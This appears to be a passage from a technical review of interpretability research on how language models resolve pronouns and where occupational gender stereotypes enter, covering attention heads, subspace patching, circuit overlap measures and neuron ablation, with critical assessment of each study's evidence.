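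Dang and colleagues compare these last two heads to the name movers in GPT-2 small. A name mover raises the score of the word it attends to, but these heads attend to "Mary" and "sister" and have to raise the score of "them", which may not appear in the prompt. Some component must therefore convert the people into a suitable pronoun. MLP layers are one candidate, since intervening on a late one strongly affected the probability of "them", but the researchers didn't investigate what these layers do.

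The experiment is better evidence about number than about reference in general. Patching "bike" into "sister" changes both how many people "them" could refer to and whether the second noun is a person, so some of the heads may respond to the difference between people and things. The researchers also studied individual heads without aiming to extract a complete circuit, and they acknowledge that the heads may not be specific to coreference. In the example of the pronoun interpretation head, gender alone would be enough to link "he" to John and "her" to Mary. A sentence about two women would better test what cues besides gender the head can use.

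### Where an occupation's stereotype could enter

To handle a pronoun when gender gives no clue, a model has to find the people in the text and choose between them. When it is predicting the next pronoun, it also has to copy an attribute of the chosen person to the last word. No single experiment here covers all these steps for pronouns in a decoder-only model, but there is some evidence for each, and an occupation's stereotype would affect each step differently.

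Gender bias can do little to help find the candidate antecedents. "Nurse" and "farmer" both name people, and either can be the antecedent of "she". Attention heads that register earlier mentions or mark a repeated word could work the same way for any occupation.

Choosing between the candidates is different, because gender is a clue there, like position, number or the meaning of the verb. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", a head could compare the gender of "she" with the gender association stored at each occupation and attend to the closer match. GPT-2's head 5-10 behaves as if it does this. The same comparison would be legitimate in "The woman examined the man because she", so the head itself need not be biased, and the bias could lie entirely in the vector at "nurse".

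A stereotype could also enter when the model copies an attribute. "The nurse said that" mentions only one person, so the model doesn't have to choose between people, and the stereotype has to act through what the model retrieves about the nurse. These prompts therefore test copying, while the nurse and farmer sentences mainly test choosing. If an earlier sentence has called the nurse "he", the model could retrieve the nurse's gender from either the text or the stereotype.

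## What happens inside when the context and the stereotype disagree

Trinley and colleagues used texts in which three ways of choosing a pronoun give three different answers. In one text, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", and then a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". The last sentence returns to the technician and has a blank before "had completed the repair". A model will fill the blank with "they" if it retrieves the pronoun the text used for the technician, "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it follows the stereotype about technicians.

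These texts are based on RUFF, a dataset that Gautam and colleagues built to test pronoun fidelity, which means reusing the pronoun a text has already given a person. RUFF contains more than five million texts about people in 60 occupations, with the pronouns "he", "she", singular "they" and the newly coined "xe". A text can have up to five distractor sentences about someone else with a different pronoun between the stated pronoun and the blank.

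Gautam and colleagues tested 37 models on RUFF. A single distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Decoder-only models got steadily worse as distractors were added. LLaMA-2-70B chose the right pronoun only 37% of the time with five distractors, when guessing would give 25%. Encoders did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added. MosaicBERT, an encoder about 500 times smaller than LLaMA-2-70B, scored 87% with five distractors.

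To find out whether stereotypes caused the errors, Gautam and colleagues recorded which pronoun each model preferred when given only the last sentence. A wrong answer that matches this pronoun suggests bias, and one that matches the distractor's pronoun suggests repetition. They left out cases where the two pronouns were the same. Bias or repetition could explain 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. In decoder-only models, the share of errors due to repetition rose with the number of distractors to just under 85%, but BERT-large's errors mostly matched its bias once there was more than one distractor. So in decoder-only models, other pronouns in the text interfere with the stated pronoun more than the stereotype does.

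A model's answers show only which pronoun it produced. A model that correctly answers "they" might have first computed "he" from "technician" and then overridden it, or it might never have used the stereotype. Trinley and colleagues looked for the competing pronouns inside the network.

### Distributed alignment search

Ordinary activation patching is too coarse for this, because a single residual-stream vector could contain the stated pronoun, the most recent one and the stereotypical one. All three could also be spread over the same neurons, so patching one neuron would change all of them. Distributed alignment search looks for a set of directions in the vector, called a subspace, that carries only one of the three.

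The method uses two texts, a base and a source. The model reads both, and the researchers take the vector *h* from the same layer in each run. They rotate both vectors with a matrix *R*, replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotate the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here *m* is 1 for the coordinates to replace and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The model then continues from the new vector.

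A two-number vector shows why the rotation helps. Suppose the model stores the pronoun in the sum of the numbers and something unrelated in their difference. The base vector is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source vector is (1, 7), with a sum of 8. Copying only the first number from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which has neither vector's sum and loses the base's difference. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the coordinates into the sum and the difference, apart from a scaling factor. The researchers can then replace only the sum and rotate back to get (5, 3), which has the source's sum of 8 and the base's difference of 2.

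Nobody knows the right rotation for a real model in advance, so the method learns it. The researchers hypothesize what the subspace carries, such as the most recent pronoun, and state which pronoun the model should choose after a swap if the hypothesis is right. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* to make the swaps produce that pronoun as often as possible. Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many coordinates to replace.

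The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model chooses the pronoun that the hypothesis predicts. *R* has as many rows and columns as the vector has numbers, which gives the search so much freedom that a high score on the training pairs would be weak evidence for the hypothesis. Trinley and colleagues therefore kept a fifth of the pairs for testing.

### Three subspaces or two

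Trinley and colleagues trained rotations for six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. They turned each text into a multiple-choice question, with "he", "she" and "they" listed after it in random order. The experiment therefore tests how models answer questions about a text, which may differ from how they continue one. "Recency" refers to the last pronoun in the story, because the last pronoun in the prompt is one of the answer options.

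They tested three mechanisms: recency, stereotype and entity binding, which retrieves the pronoun the text gave the technician. In every model, they could recover each mechanism to some degree from at least one layer. The best scores ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 for recency, from 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype and from 0.62 to 1.00 for binding. No mechanism had the highest score in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three had their best score at the same layer.

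A high score doesn't show that a subspace carries only one kind of information, because two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three sets of 14,400 text pairs. In each set, two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source text and the remaining one is free to differ. They then took each trained rotation, froze it and tested it on all three sets. These are the scores for three of the models:

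| Model | Rotation trained for | Binding and stereotype agree | Recency and stereotype agree | Binding and recency agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binding | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| | Stereotype | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Recency | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Binding | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | Stereotype | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Recency | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
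| | Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| | Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the binding and stereotype rotations do well and badly on the same sets, while the recency rotation shows the opposite pattern. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding and stereotype behave as one overlapping subspace and that recency is distinct. This is hard to reconcile with their broader claim to have recovered three separable subspaces, since the transfer test supports only two.

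The overlap between the binding and stereotype subspaces is itself uncertain. In Gemma-2-9B, their scores differ by 0.19 on one set and 0.26 on another. Similar scores also don't prove that two rotations found the same directions, because swapping different subspaces can have the same effect on the answer. Measuring the angles between the subspaces would test this more directly.

The experiment also doesn't fully support the labels "stereotype" and "binding". Trinley and colleagues define the stereotypical pronoun as the one a model prefers for an occupation without other context. OLMo-2-1B prefers "he" for nearly every occupation, including nurse, while OLMo-2-7B prefers "she" for engineers, firefighters and surgeons. People would not recognise these model-specific defaults as stereotypes. When the default is always "he", a subspace can score well by making "he" more likely, without containing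 anything about the occupation. This affects the strongest stereotype result, from Qwen2.5-7B, which also prefers "he" for almost every occupation. The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are easier to interpret, since both prefer "she" for nurses and librarians and "he" for mechanics.

Gautam and colleagues warn that the correct pronoun in RUFF is always the first one in the text. In a test of binding on RUFF, a subspace that encoded "the first pronoun" would therefore look the same as one that encoded "the technician's pronoun".

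The text pairs are another reason for doubt. In the examples that Trinley and colleagues print, the source text mentions only the technician and has one pronoun, so its most recent pronoun is the technician's. Yet in two of the three examples, the printed label for recency is a different pronoun, apparently taken from the base text. The stereotype is the same in both texts because the occupation is the same. If the other pairs follow these examples, a swap could succeed for stereotype in any of the sets, and for recency in two of them, without transferring either. It would only have to weaken whatever favoured a different pronoun in the base text.

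### How much of the behaviour the mechanisms explain

Trinley and colleagues next combined the mechanisms in one formula, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done for names and foods. If binding predicts the pronoun *g*, recency *r* and stereotype *s*, the formula gives each candidate pronoun *a* the score

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = w_{G}\,[a=g] + w_{R}(r)\,[a=r] + w_{S}(s)\,[a=s]$$

Each bracket equals 1 or 0, as in the earlier formula. The weights for recency and stereotype can differ between "he", "she" and "they", but binding has the same weight for all three.

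Trinley and colleagues fitted the formula to ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. The similarity between the formula's probabilities and the models' ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. They describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour, but these figures are not the share of answers predicted correctly. The measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, can also be high even for a poor fit when there are only three options. If a model gave one pronoun a probability of 60% and the other two 20% each, a formula that always gave each pronoun one third would score about 0.95.

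High scores are easy to get even with simpler versions of the formula. Similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 with binding alone and from 0.87 to 0.99 with stereotype alone. In OLMo-2-1B, stereotype alone scored 0.991, compared with 0.995 for the full formula. Because this model nearly always defaults to "he", much of that fit may be a preference for one pronoun.

Removing binding from the full formula never changed the similarity by more than 0.024, and in OLMo-2-13B the similarity rose from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that binding contributes little. The formula may explain part of this, because it has three adjustable weights each for recency and stereotype but only one for binding. The increase in OLMo-2-13B also raises doubts about the fitting, since the full formula could have matched the simpler one by setting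 the weight for binding to zero.

The models' ordinary answers contradict the inference more directly. With one distractor, Gemma-2-9B still chose the right pronoun 80.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 82.0%. Repeating the most recent pronoun would always be wrong in these texts, and following a default would be right about a third of the time. These two models must be using the technician's stated pronoun, or at least the first pronoun in the text. The formula may not reflect this because Trinley and colleagues fitted it to runs in which they had overwritten the base text's residual-stream vector with the source's, rather than to ordinary runs.

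### Removing the heads that retrieve the stated pronoun

Earlier work found that language models copy text by two routes, one that repeats exact tokens and one that copies whole words as concepts. Trinley and colleagues proposed that recency uses the token route, and that binding and stereotype both use the concept route because both retrieve a pronoun through the occupation.

To find the heads on the concept route, they compared texts in which the customer's sentence comes just before the blank with texts in which the technician's does. The correct pronoun is the same in both orders. They took each head's output at the last position in the first kind of text, patched it into the second, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun rose. This method favours heads that support the correct pronoun more strongly when another pronoun is more recent. A head that supported the correct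 pronoun equally in both orders would score zero, even if it were essential.

They then switched off the highest-scoring heads together on 50 texts not used in the search. The last column gives the change in accuracy when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
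| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The result for OLMo-2-1B is the clearest causal evidence in the study. Eleven heads account for most of the model's success on these texts, and the comparison with random heads rules out general damage. Accuracy also fell well below the one third expected from guessing, so the model must have preferred a wrong pronoun, probably the customer's, which is the most recent in these texts.

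In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the selected heads did no more harm than switching off random ones. Trinley and colleagues suggest that this model spreads the work over more heads. Backup heads could produce the same result, as they did for names in GPT-2 small.

The 50 texts were also unusually easy for OLMo-2-1B. It scored 0.94 on them before the ablation, but only 42.8% on the wider set of texts with one distractor. In the printed example, the correct pronoun is "he", which is also the model's default. Some of the eleven heads may therefore support the default instead of retrieving what the text stated.

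This matters for the claim that binding and stereotype share a route. If the stated pronoun and the stereotype are both "he", a fall in accuracy does not reveal which one the heads were carrying. The evidence that binding and stereotype share these heads is therefore indirect. It rests on the transfer test and the argument that both depend on the occupation. A direct test would switch off the same eleven heads in a text where the technician has no stated pronoun. If the heads also carry the stereotype, the preference for "he" should collapse there too. This test would need a model whose default pronoun varies by occupation, unlike OLMo-2-1B's.

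For the token route, Trinley and colleagues found no small set of influential heads. OLMo-2-1B's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.44 only after they switched off 72 heads, and switching off 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which they interpret as a sign that the two routes compete. But in the printed example for this test, the technician's sentence comes last, so the most recent pronoun is also the correct one. It is unclear why a head that repeats the most recent pronoun would lower accuracy there.

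### A stated gender that doesn't reach the occupation word

The head experiments concern the end of the text, where the model chooses a pronoun. A stated gender could also change how the model represents the occupation word itself. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in a BERT model they trained from scratch on Dutch, using sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber").

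They first collected the model's vectors for clearly male and clearly female words in many natural contexts and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary defines a gender axis. They then checked which side of the boundary the vector for "loodgieter" in the test sentence fell on. If the model had combined the noun with the pronoun, the vector should fall on the female side after "zij" and on the male side after "hij" ("he").

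By about the twentieth pass through the training data, the model's vectors clearly separated male from female words. But the vectors for occupations fell on the correct side far more often when the pronoun agreed with the stereotype than when it went against it. Many Dutch job titles were historically male but now apply to anyone, and their vectors tended to stay on the male side even when the sentence was explicitly about a woman.

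This fits Prakash and Lee's finding that early layers add a gender association at the occupation word. In the Dutch model, a pronoun in the same short sentence often failed to reverse that association. The model may still use the pronoun, since the information could remain in the vector at "zij" and an attention head could retrieve it later. The gender axis is also a probe, so the experiment shows what the noun's vector contains but not what the model then predicts. To connect the two, one could add a second sentence about the plumber, with a blank for the pronoun, and check whether the model predicts the wrong pronoun more often when the noun's vector is on the wrong side of the gender axis.

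### Asking the model to reason first

If a model follows the stereotype because it answers too quickly, letting it reason first might help. Chain-of-thought prompting adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with and without chain-of-thought prompting on four sets of multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question offers a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one and an option such as "Cannot be determined", which is always correct because the text gives too little information. The stereotype therefore conflicts with a lack of evidence rather than with a stated pronoun.

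Reasoning raised accuracy on the BBQ benchmark from 43% to 76% for Llama-3-8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral-7B. But on StereoSet, another benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 69% for Qwen2.5-32B.

To see what changed inside three Qwen models, Pearman and colleagues computed a stereotype attention score for each head. The score is a weighted logarithm of the ratio between the head's attention to the stereotypical answer and its attention to the anti-stereotypical one, summed over prompt positions. It is positive if the head attends more to the stereotypical answer and negative if it attends more to the other. A score near zero can mean that the head attends to both equally or hardly attends to either.

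The scores were positive when a model gave a stereotypical answer, negative when it gave an anti-stereotypical one, and close to zero when it chose "Cannot be determined". The largest changes occurred in a few clusters of heads, around layer 8 and in layers 14 to 17 in Qwen2.5-7B, and around layer 20 and in layers 35 to 38 in the two larger models. Reasoning brought the scores closer to zero overall because the heads divided their attention more evenly between the two answers, not because they paid less attention to both. It did not consistently bring the scores closer to zero for the heads in the clusters.

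Pearman and colleagues consider these heads central to how the models choose an answer, but they didn't switch any of them off. A head that attends to whichever option the model is about to pick would produce the same scores, and would do so on geography questions too. Running the analysis on questions unrelated to gender would show whether the clusters are specific to bias.

Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict from the model's hidden vectors which kind of answer it would give. Most probes did well, in layers with high-scoring heads and in layers without them. Reasoning made the probes less accurate for Qwen2.5-7B and for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, but more accurate for Qwen2.5-32B. They conclude that reasoning leaves the underlying representation of bias in place. The probes support a weaker claim, because they predict the model's answer, which any network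 has to encode before giving it. Pearman and colleagues also acknowledge that leakage between training and test data could have inflated the results.

### Small circuits that resist the stereotype

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, searched for a circuit in cases where the model chose the stereotypical answer over the correct one. They gave Llama-3-8B sentences based on WinoBias, such as one in which a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and asked it to complete "The pronoun she refers to the". Here the right answer is the doctor and the stereotypical one is the nurse. Llama-3-8B gave the right answer to 34.5% of such prompts and the stereotypical one to 64.8%. When the two occupations were swapped, so that the right answer matched the stereotype, it was right 81.6% of the time.

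Automatic searches usually treat a connection between two components as one item, whatever word it operates on. If a connection pushes strongly towards "doctor" at one word and equally strongly towards "nurse" at another, its average effect is zero and the search discards it. Haklay and colleagues instead scored each connection separately at each position, using gradients to estimate the effect of patching it. The sentences differ in length, so the researchers divided them into matching parts, such as the first person mentioned, the verb and the pronoun, and combined the scores within each part.

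The complete graph for these prompts has about 34 million edges on average. Haklay and colleagues built circuits of increasing size by repeatedly adding the edge with the largest estimated effect in either direction. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical prompts, then measured faithfulness as how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They plot the results for circuits of roughly two thousand to several million edges and don't single out one as the mechanism. Distinguishing positions gave higher faithfulness with much smaller circuits.

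The search used only prompts on which the full model had given the stereotypical answer, so a faithful circuit should give that answer too. Many small circuits instead gave the correct answer, the doctor. Larger circuits gave the stereotypical answer more often.

Some of the strongest connections in Llama-3-8B therefore support the right answer even when the model as a whole gets it wrong. The model may work out the referent with relatively few connections, while the stereotype acts through a larger number of weaker ones. But the order in which the search adds connections could produce the same pattern, because it ranks them by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers at once. They didn't examine individual components, so it remains unknown whether the connections that turn the answer from the doctor to the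 nurse belong to identifiable heads.

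## How much the circuits for stereotype, factual gender and reference overlap

If stereotypes have their own subcircuit, a search on "The nurse said that" should find different connections from a search on "The woman said that". Veloso and Schütze ran such searches on two language models and concluded that gender bias and factual gender are "severely entangled". To judge that conclusion, we need to know what it means for two circuits to be the same, and the two measures researchers use can give conflicting results.

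### Two measures of sameness

Intersection over union (IoU) counts shared parts. For two circuits *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

where the top is the number of edges that both circuits contain and the bottom is the number that at least one contains. Researchers can count nodes in the same way. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The measure penalises differences in size. A circuit of 100 edges and one of 1,000 can't score above 0.1, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

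Cross-task faithfulness measures what a circuit can do. Researchers take the circuit they found on one task and run the model on the prompts of another. Every edge outside the circuit carries its value from a corrupted prompt, as in ACDC. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the result on a common scale:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Here *m* is the full model's performance on the second task, measured, for example, by the gap between the logits of "she" and "he". *m*<sub>∅</sub> is the full model's performance on the corrupted prompts, and *m<sub>C</sub>* is the circuit's performance. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

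An invented example shows how IoU and cross-task scores can differ widely. Suppose the circuits for "nurse" and "woman" have 100 edges each and share ten, which gives an IoU of 10/190, or about 0.05. If those ten edges carry 80% of the effect in both tasks, each circuit will still score about 0.8 on the other's task. Now suppose each circuit has only ten edges and they share nine, which gives an IoU of 9/11, or about 0.82. If gender information can enter each circuit only through the one edge that isn't shared, each circuit will score 0 on the other's task.

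Something similar to the second case happens in practice. Hanna and colleagues describe an automatically found circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small that had zero faithfulness, even though it contained at least 90% of the nodes in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

Across pairs of tasks in GPT-2 small, node overlap correlates strongly (0.86) with how faithful one task's circuit is on the other task, but Hanna and colleagues warn that moderate overlap predicts little. In one of their tasks, the model names the category of a thing, as in "diamonds, and other", and in another it names the country a capital belongs to. The two circuits have a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit has only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit is much larger, and a large circuit is more likely to include the components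 another task needs. High faithfulness in one direction may therefore reflect size as much as a shared mechanism.

### Scoring edges with EAP-IG

Prakash and Lee used attribution patching to score attention heads. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges in the same way. For the edge from component *u* to component *v*, it multiplies the change in *u*'s output between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient at *v*'s input. The gradient indicates how sensitive the result is to small changes in that input.

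EAP's estimate fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose an activation widens the gap between "she" and "he" by 1 for each unit up to 1 and has no effect beyond that. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, so corrupting it narrows the gap by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

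$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

*z<sub>u</sub>* and *z′<sub>u</sub>* are the outputs of *u* on the clean and the corrupted prompt. *z* and *z′* without a subscript are the word embeddings of the two prompts, *L* is the performance measure with its sign reversed, and *m* is now the number of blends, usually five. In the example, suppose the activation is 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 in the five blends. The gradient of the gap is 1 in the first blend and 0 in the others, so the average gradient is 0.2. Multiplying it by the change of −3 gives an estimated effect of −0.6. The true effect is −1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

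EAP-IG is better at picking out the most important edges than at estimating their effects. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that its estimates were not consistently more accurate than EAP's, although its circuits were at least as faithful. On prompts such as "The nurse said that", actual patching gave more faithful circuits of up to 500 edges, but EAP-IG also reached a faithfulness above 0.8.

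### The GKnow comparison

Veloso and Schütze built GKnow to vary what a prompt reveals about gender, which they call the assumption, separately from what the model has to predict. Each can be a pronoun, an explicit gender word such as "woman" or "female", a name, another factually gendered noun such as "sister", or a stereotypical term such as "nurse" or "nurturing person". Pairing each kind of assumption with each different kind of prediction gives 20 combinations, of which eight involve a stereotype and twelve involve only factual gender. The full dataset has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992.

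They tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. When the prediction was a name, a noun like "sister" or a stereotypical term, the models gave the expected word a probability of about 0.2% at most, so the main circuit analysis covers only the other two kinds of prediction:

| Assumption | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | not used | "She identifies as" (female) |
| Gender word | "The woman is nice, isn't" (she) | not used |
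| Name | "Mary is nice, isn't" (she) | "Mary identifies as" (female) |
| Factual noun | "The sister is nice, isn't" (she) | "The sister identifies as" (female) |
| Stereotypical term | "The nurse is nice, isn't" (she) | "The nurse identifies as" (female) |

For each of these eight subsets, they ranked the model's edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 10,000, then 20,000 and so on, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains less than 1% of either model's edges, and a circuit of 100,000 contains less than 7%.

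They describe the overlap between stereotypical and factual circuits as high, and cross-task faithfulness was also high. In Llama, circuits for predicting a gender word recovered an average of 77.2% of performance on gender-word tasks and 72.9% on pronoun tasks, so the kind of word the model had to produce made only a small difference. Circuits for names transferred worst and circuits for factual nouns best, perhaps because those nouns are more varied.

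The circuit for predicting a gender word from a stereotype had a faithfulness of 1.0 on prompts that give the gender with a pronoun, such as "She identifies as", meaning it fully recovered the model's performance. It did better than the circuit found on the pronoun prompts. That is possible because each search stopped at the first circuit to pass 80%, and because omitting edges that work against the expected answer can improve a circuit's score. The result shows that the stereotype circuit contains enough to do the factual task, but not that the two tasks use the same mechanism.

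### Is 77% a lot?

GKnow has no control circuit unrelated to gender, so we can't tell from GKnow alone whether 77% is unusual or whether any two circuits of this size would reach a similar figure.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) is the closest substitute. It used EAP-IG to find circuits for tasks ranging from verb agreement to recalling capitals, in five models that included Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B. Formal tasks concern the form of language, while functional tasks require facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks, 0.14 between functional tasks, and 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on the direction. The gender circuits in GKnow transfer much better.

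The comparison is inexact. The circuits in the 2025 study contained on average between 0.7% and 3% of a model's edges, and those in GKnow may be larger. The tasks in the 2025 study also differ in their sentences and answers, whereas GKnow varies only the subject of similar sentences. A better control would keep the sentences similar and change the property, for instance from gender to number, by comparing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "The nurses are nice, aren't". If the circuit for number also recovered most of the performance on gender, the shared edges would be a general route from subject to pronoun.

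The corrupted prompts are a more serious problem. Veloso and Schütze replaced female-stereotyped nouns such as "nurse" with nouns that are male by definition, such as "man", and replaced male-stereotyped nouns with nouns that are female by definition. The difference between the original and corrupted prompts therefore mixes the stereotype of "nurse" with the factual gender of "man", as in Vig and colleagues' neuron experiment.

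Figures that Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 small show how large each part can be. On prompts with stereotyped occupations, the average logit gap in favour of the stereotypical pronoun was 0.88. On the corrupted prompts it was −3.22. A circuit that left the model with no preference between "he" and "she" would score

$$F = \frac{0 - (-3.22)}{0.88 - (-3.22)} \approx 0.79$$

That is almost the 0.80 that Veloso and Schütze required. Their average probabilities suggest about 0.75 for Llama, if we use the factual prompts as a rough substitute for the corrupted ones.

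If a model kept its stereotypes in components that play no part in factual gender, the factual circuit could still score nearly 0.8 on the stereotype task by blocking the maleness of "man". The search for a stereotype circuit would also pick up edges that carry factual gender, because these would account for most of the difference between the two prompts, and the resulting circuit would then do well on factual tasks. We would therefore expect this design to produce high faithfulness in both directions even if stereotypes had their own components. Patching between two occupations with opposite stereotypes, as Prakash and Lee did, would avoid the problem.

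The stereotype tasks may also partly measure a general preference for "he", which could account for some of Llama's performance on male-stereotyped subjects. Llama gave "he" an average probability of 55% after those subjects, but gave "she" only 15% after female-stereotyped ones.

These circuits are also too coarse to show where a stereotype is stored, because the search treats a whole MLP layer as one node. If some neurons in an early layer linked "nurse" to female and others linked "woman" to female, both circuits would contain the same node and could contain the same edges. Hanna and colleagues found in 2025 that every circuit they examined included every MLP layer, and that most of the edges shared by all circuits ran from one MLP layer to another. Removing those shared edges shrank the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

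An IoU of 0.11 is well above the value of about 0.015 expected for two random circuits that each contain 3% of a model's edges. The circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a country's capital had an IoU of only 0.43, although the two tasks are nearly the same, so even circuits with a "high" overlap can leave most of their combined edges unshared.

### Switching off stereotype neurons

Veloso and Schütze ran a finer test, on individual neurons inside the MLP layers. They scored the neurons with integrated gradients, which raises a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value, averages the gradient of the expected word's probability over those steps, and multiplies the average by the activation. They computed the scores on stereotypical prompts with a gender word as the answer, because someone trying to remove bias would start with stereotypes. They then set the highest-scoring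 neurons to zero.

Each figure in the table is the percentage of probability that Llama assigned to one of three candidate words. For female subjects, these are the female word, the male word, and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

| Prompts | Neurons set to zero | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Stereotypical | 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
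| Factual | 0 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Factual | 50 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

Neurons chosen for their role in stereotypes also help the model with factual gender. Llama preferred the expected word on all the factual prompts before the ablation, and on about 90% of them with 50 of these neurons switched off.

Veloso and Schütze treat the fall on factual prompts as damage. The change on stereotypical prompts is harder to judge, because the neutral word gained all the probability that the expected word lost, plus some from the opposite word. If a model ought to avoid guessing a nurse's gender, this is an improvement. The shift is also fairly selective, since the neutral word gained about 26 points on stereotypical prompts and about 6 on factual ones.

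But the neutral word often doesn't fit. Of the 41 pronoun templates, 30 end in a tag question, and many of these use "isn't" or "doesn't", which makes "they" ungrammatical, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't they". "Person" doesn't answer a question about someone's gender. A higher probability for these words could mean that the model has become more neutral or worse at completing the sentence.

Comparing only the two gendered words gives a different result. On stereotypical prompts, the expected word was about 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one before the ablation and 2.0 times as likely afterwards. On factual prompts, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5. These figures are approximate because they are ratios of averages. If being unbiased means giving "he" and "she" equal odds after "nurse", the ablation barely reduced the bias, but it roughly halved the preference for the right word after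 "woman". This comparison is better evidence of entanglement than the fall in the expected word's probability.

Some of the effect may have nothing to do with gender. Veloso and Schütze counted the kinds of words among OLMo's ten most likely continuations of stereotypical pronoun prompts. After they switched off five neurons, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. Some of these neurons must help the model predict pronouns of any gender. The table above can't show this damage, because it divides the probability among only three words.

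The results also depend on the method of ablation. When Veloso and Schütze replaced the 50 neurons in Llama with their average activations instead of zeros, the expected word fell only to 61.5% on stereotypical prompts and to 88.2% on factual ones. So either zeroing exaggerated the neurons' importance, or the averages preserved some of the information they carried. In OLMo, averaging had a large effect, especially on factual prompts, where the expected word fell from 90.1% to 57.5%. On stereotypical prompts, it fell from 63.7% to 49.8%.

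As a control, they set 50 random neurons in Llama to zero, which changed the probabilities by at most 0.02 points. This rules out that zeroing any 50 neurons would have the same effect, but the comparison is weak because most neurons hardly matter for any one prediction. A stricter control would use neurons that scored highly on an unrelated task, such as choosing between singular and plural.

They also tested more directly for a separate stereotype subcircuit by setting to zero 50 of the neurons that appeared only in the stereotypical set. On stereotypical prompts, the probability of the expected word rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%, and the model's preferred answers did not change. If a small group of stereotype-specific neurons were responsible for the bias, switching them off should have reduced it. However, excluding shared neurons may have excluded the strongest ones, and the rest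 may have been too weak to have any effect.

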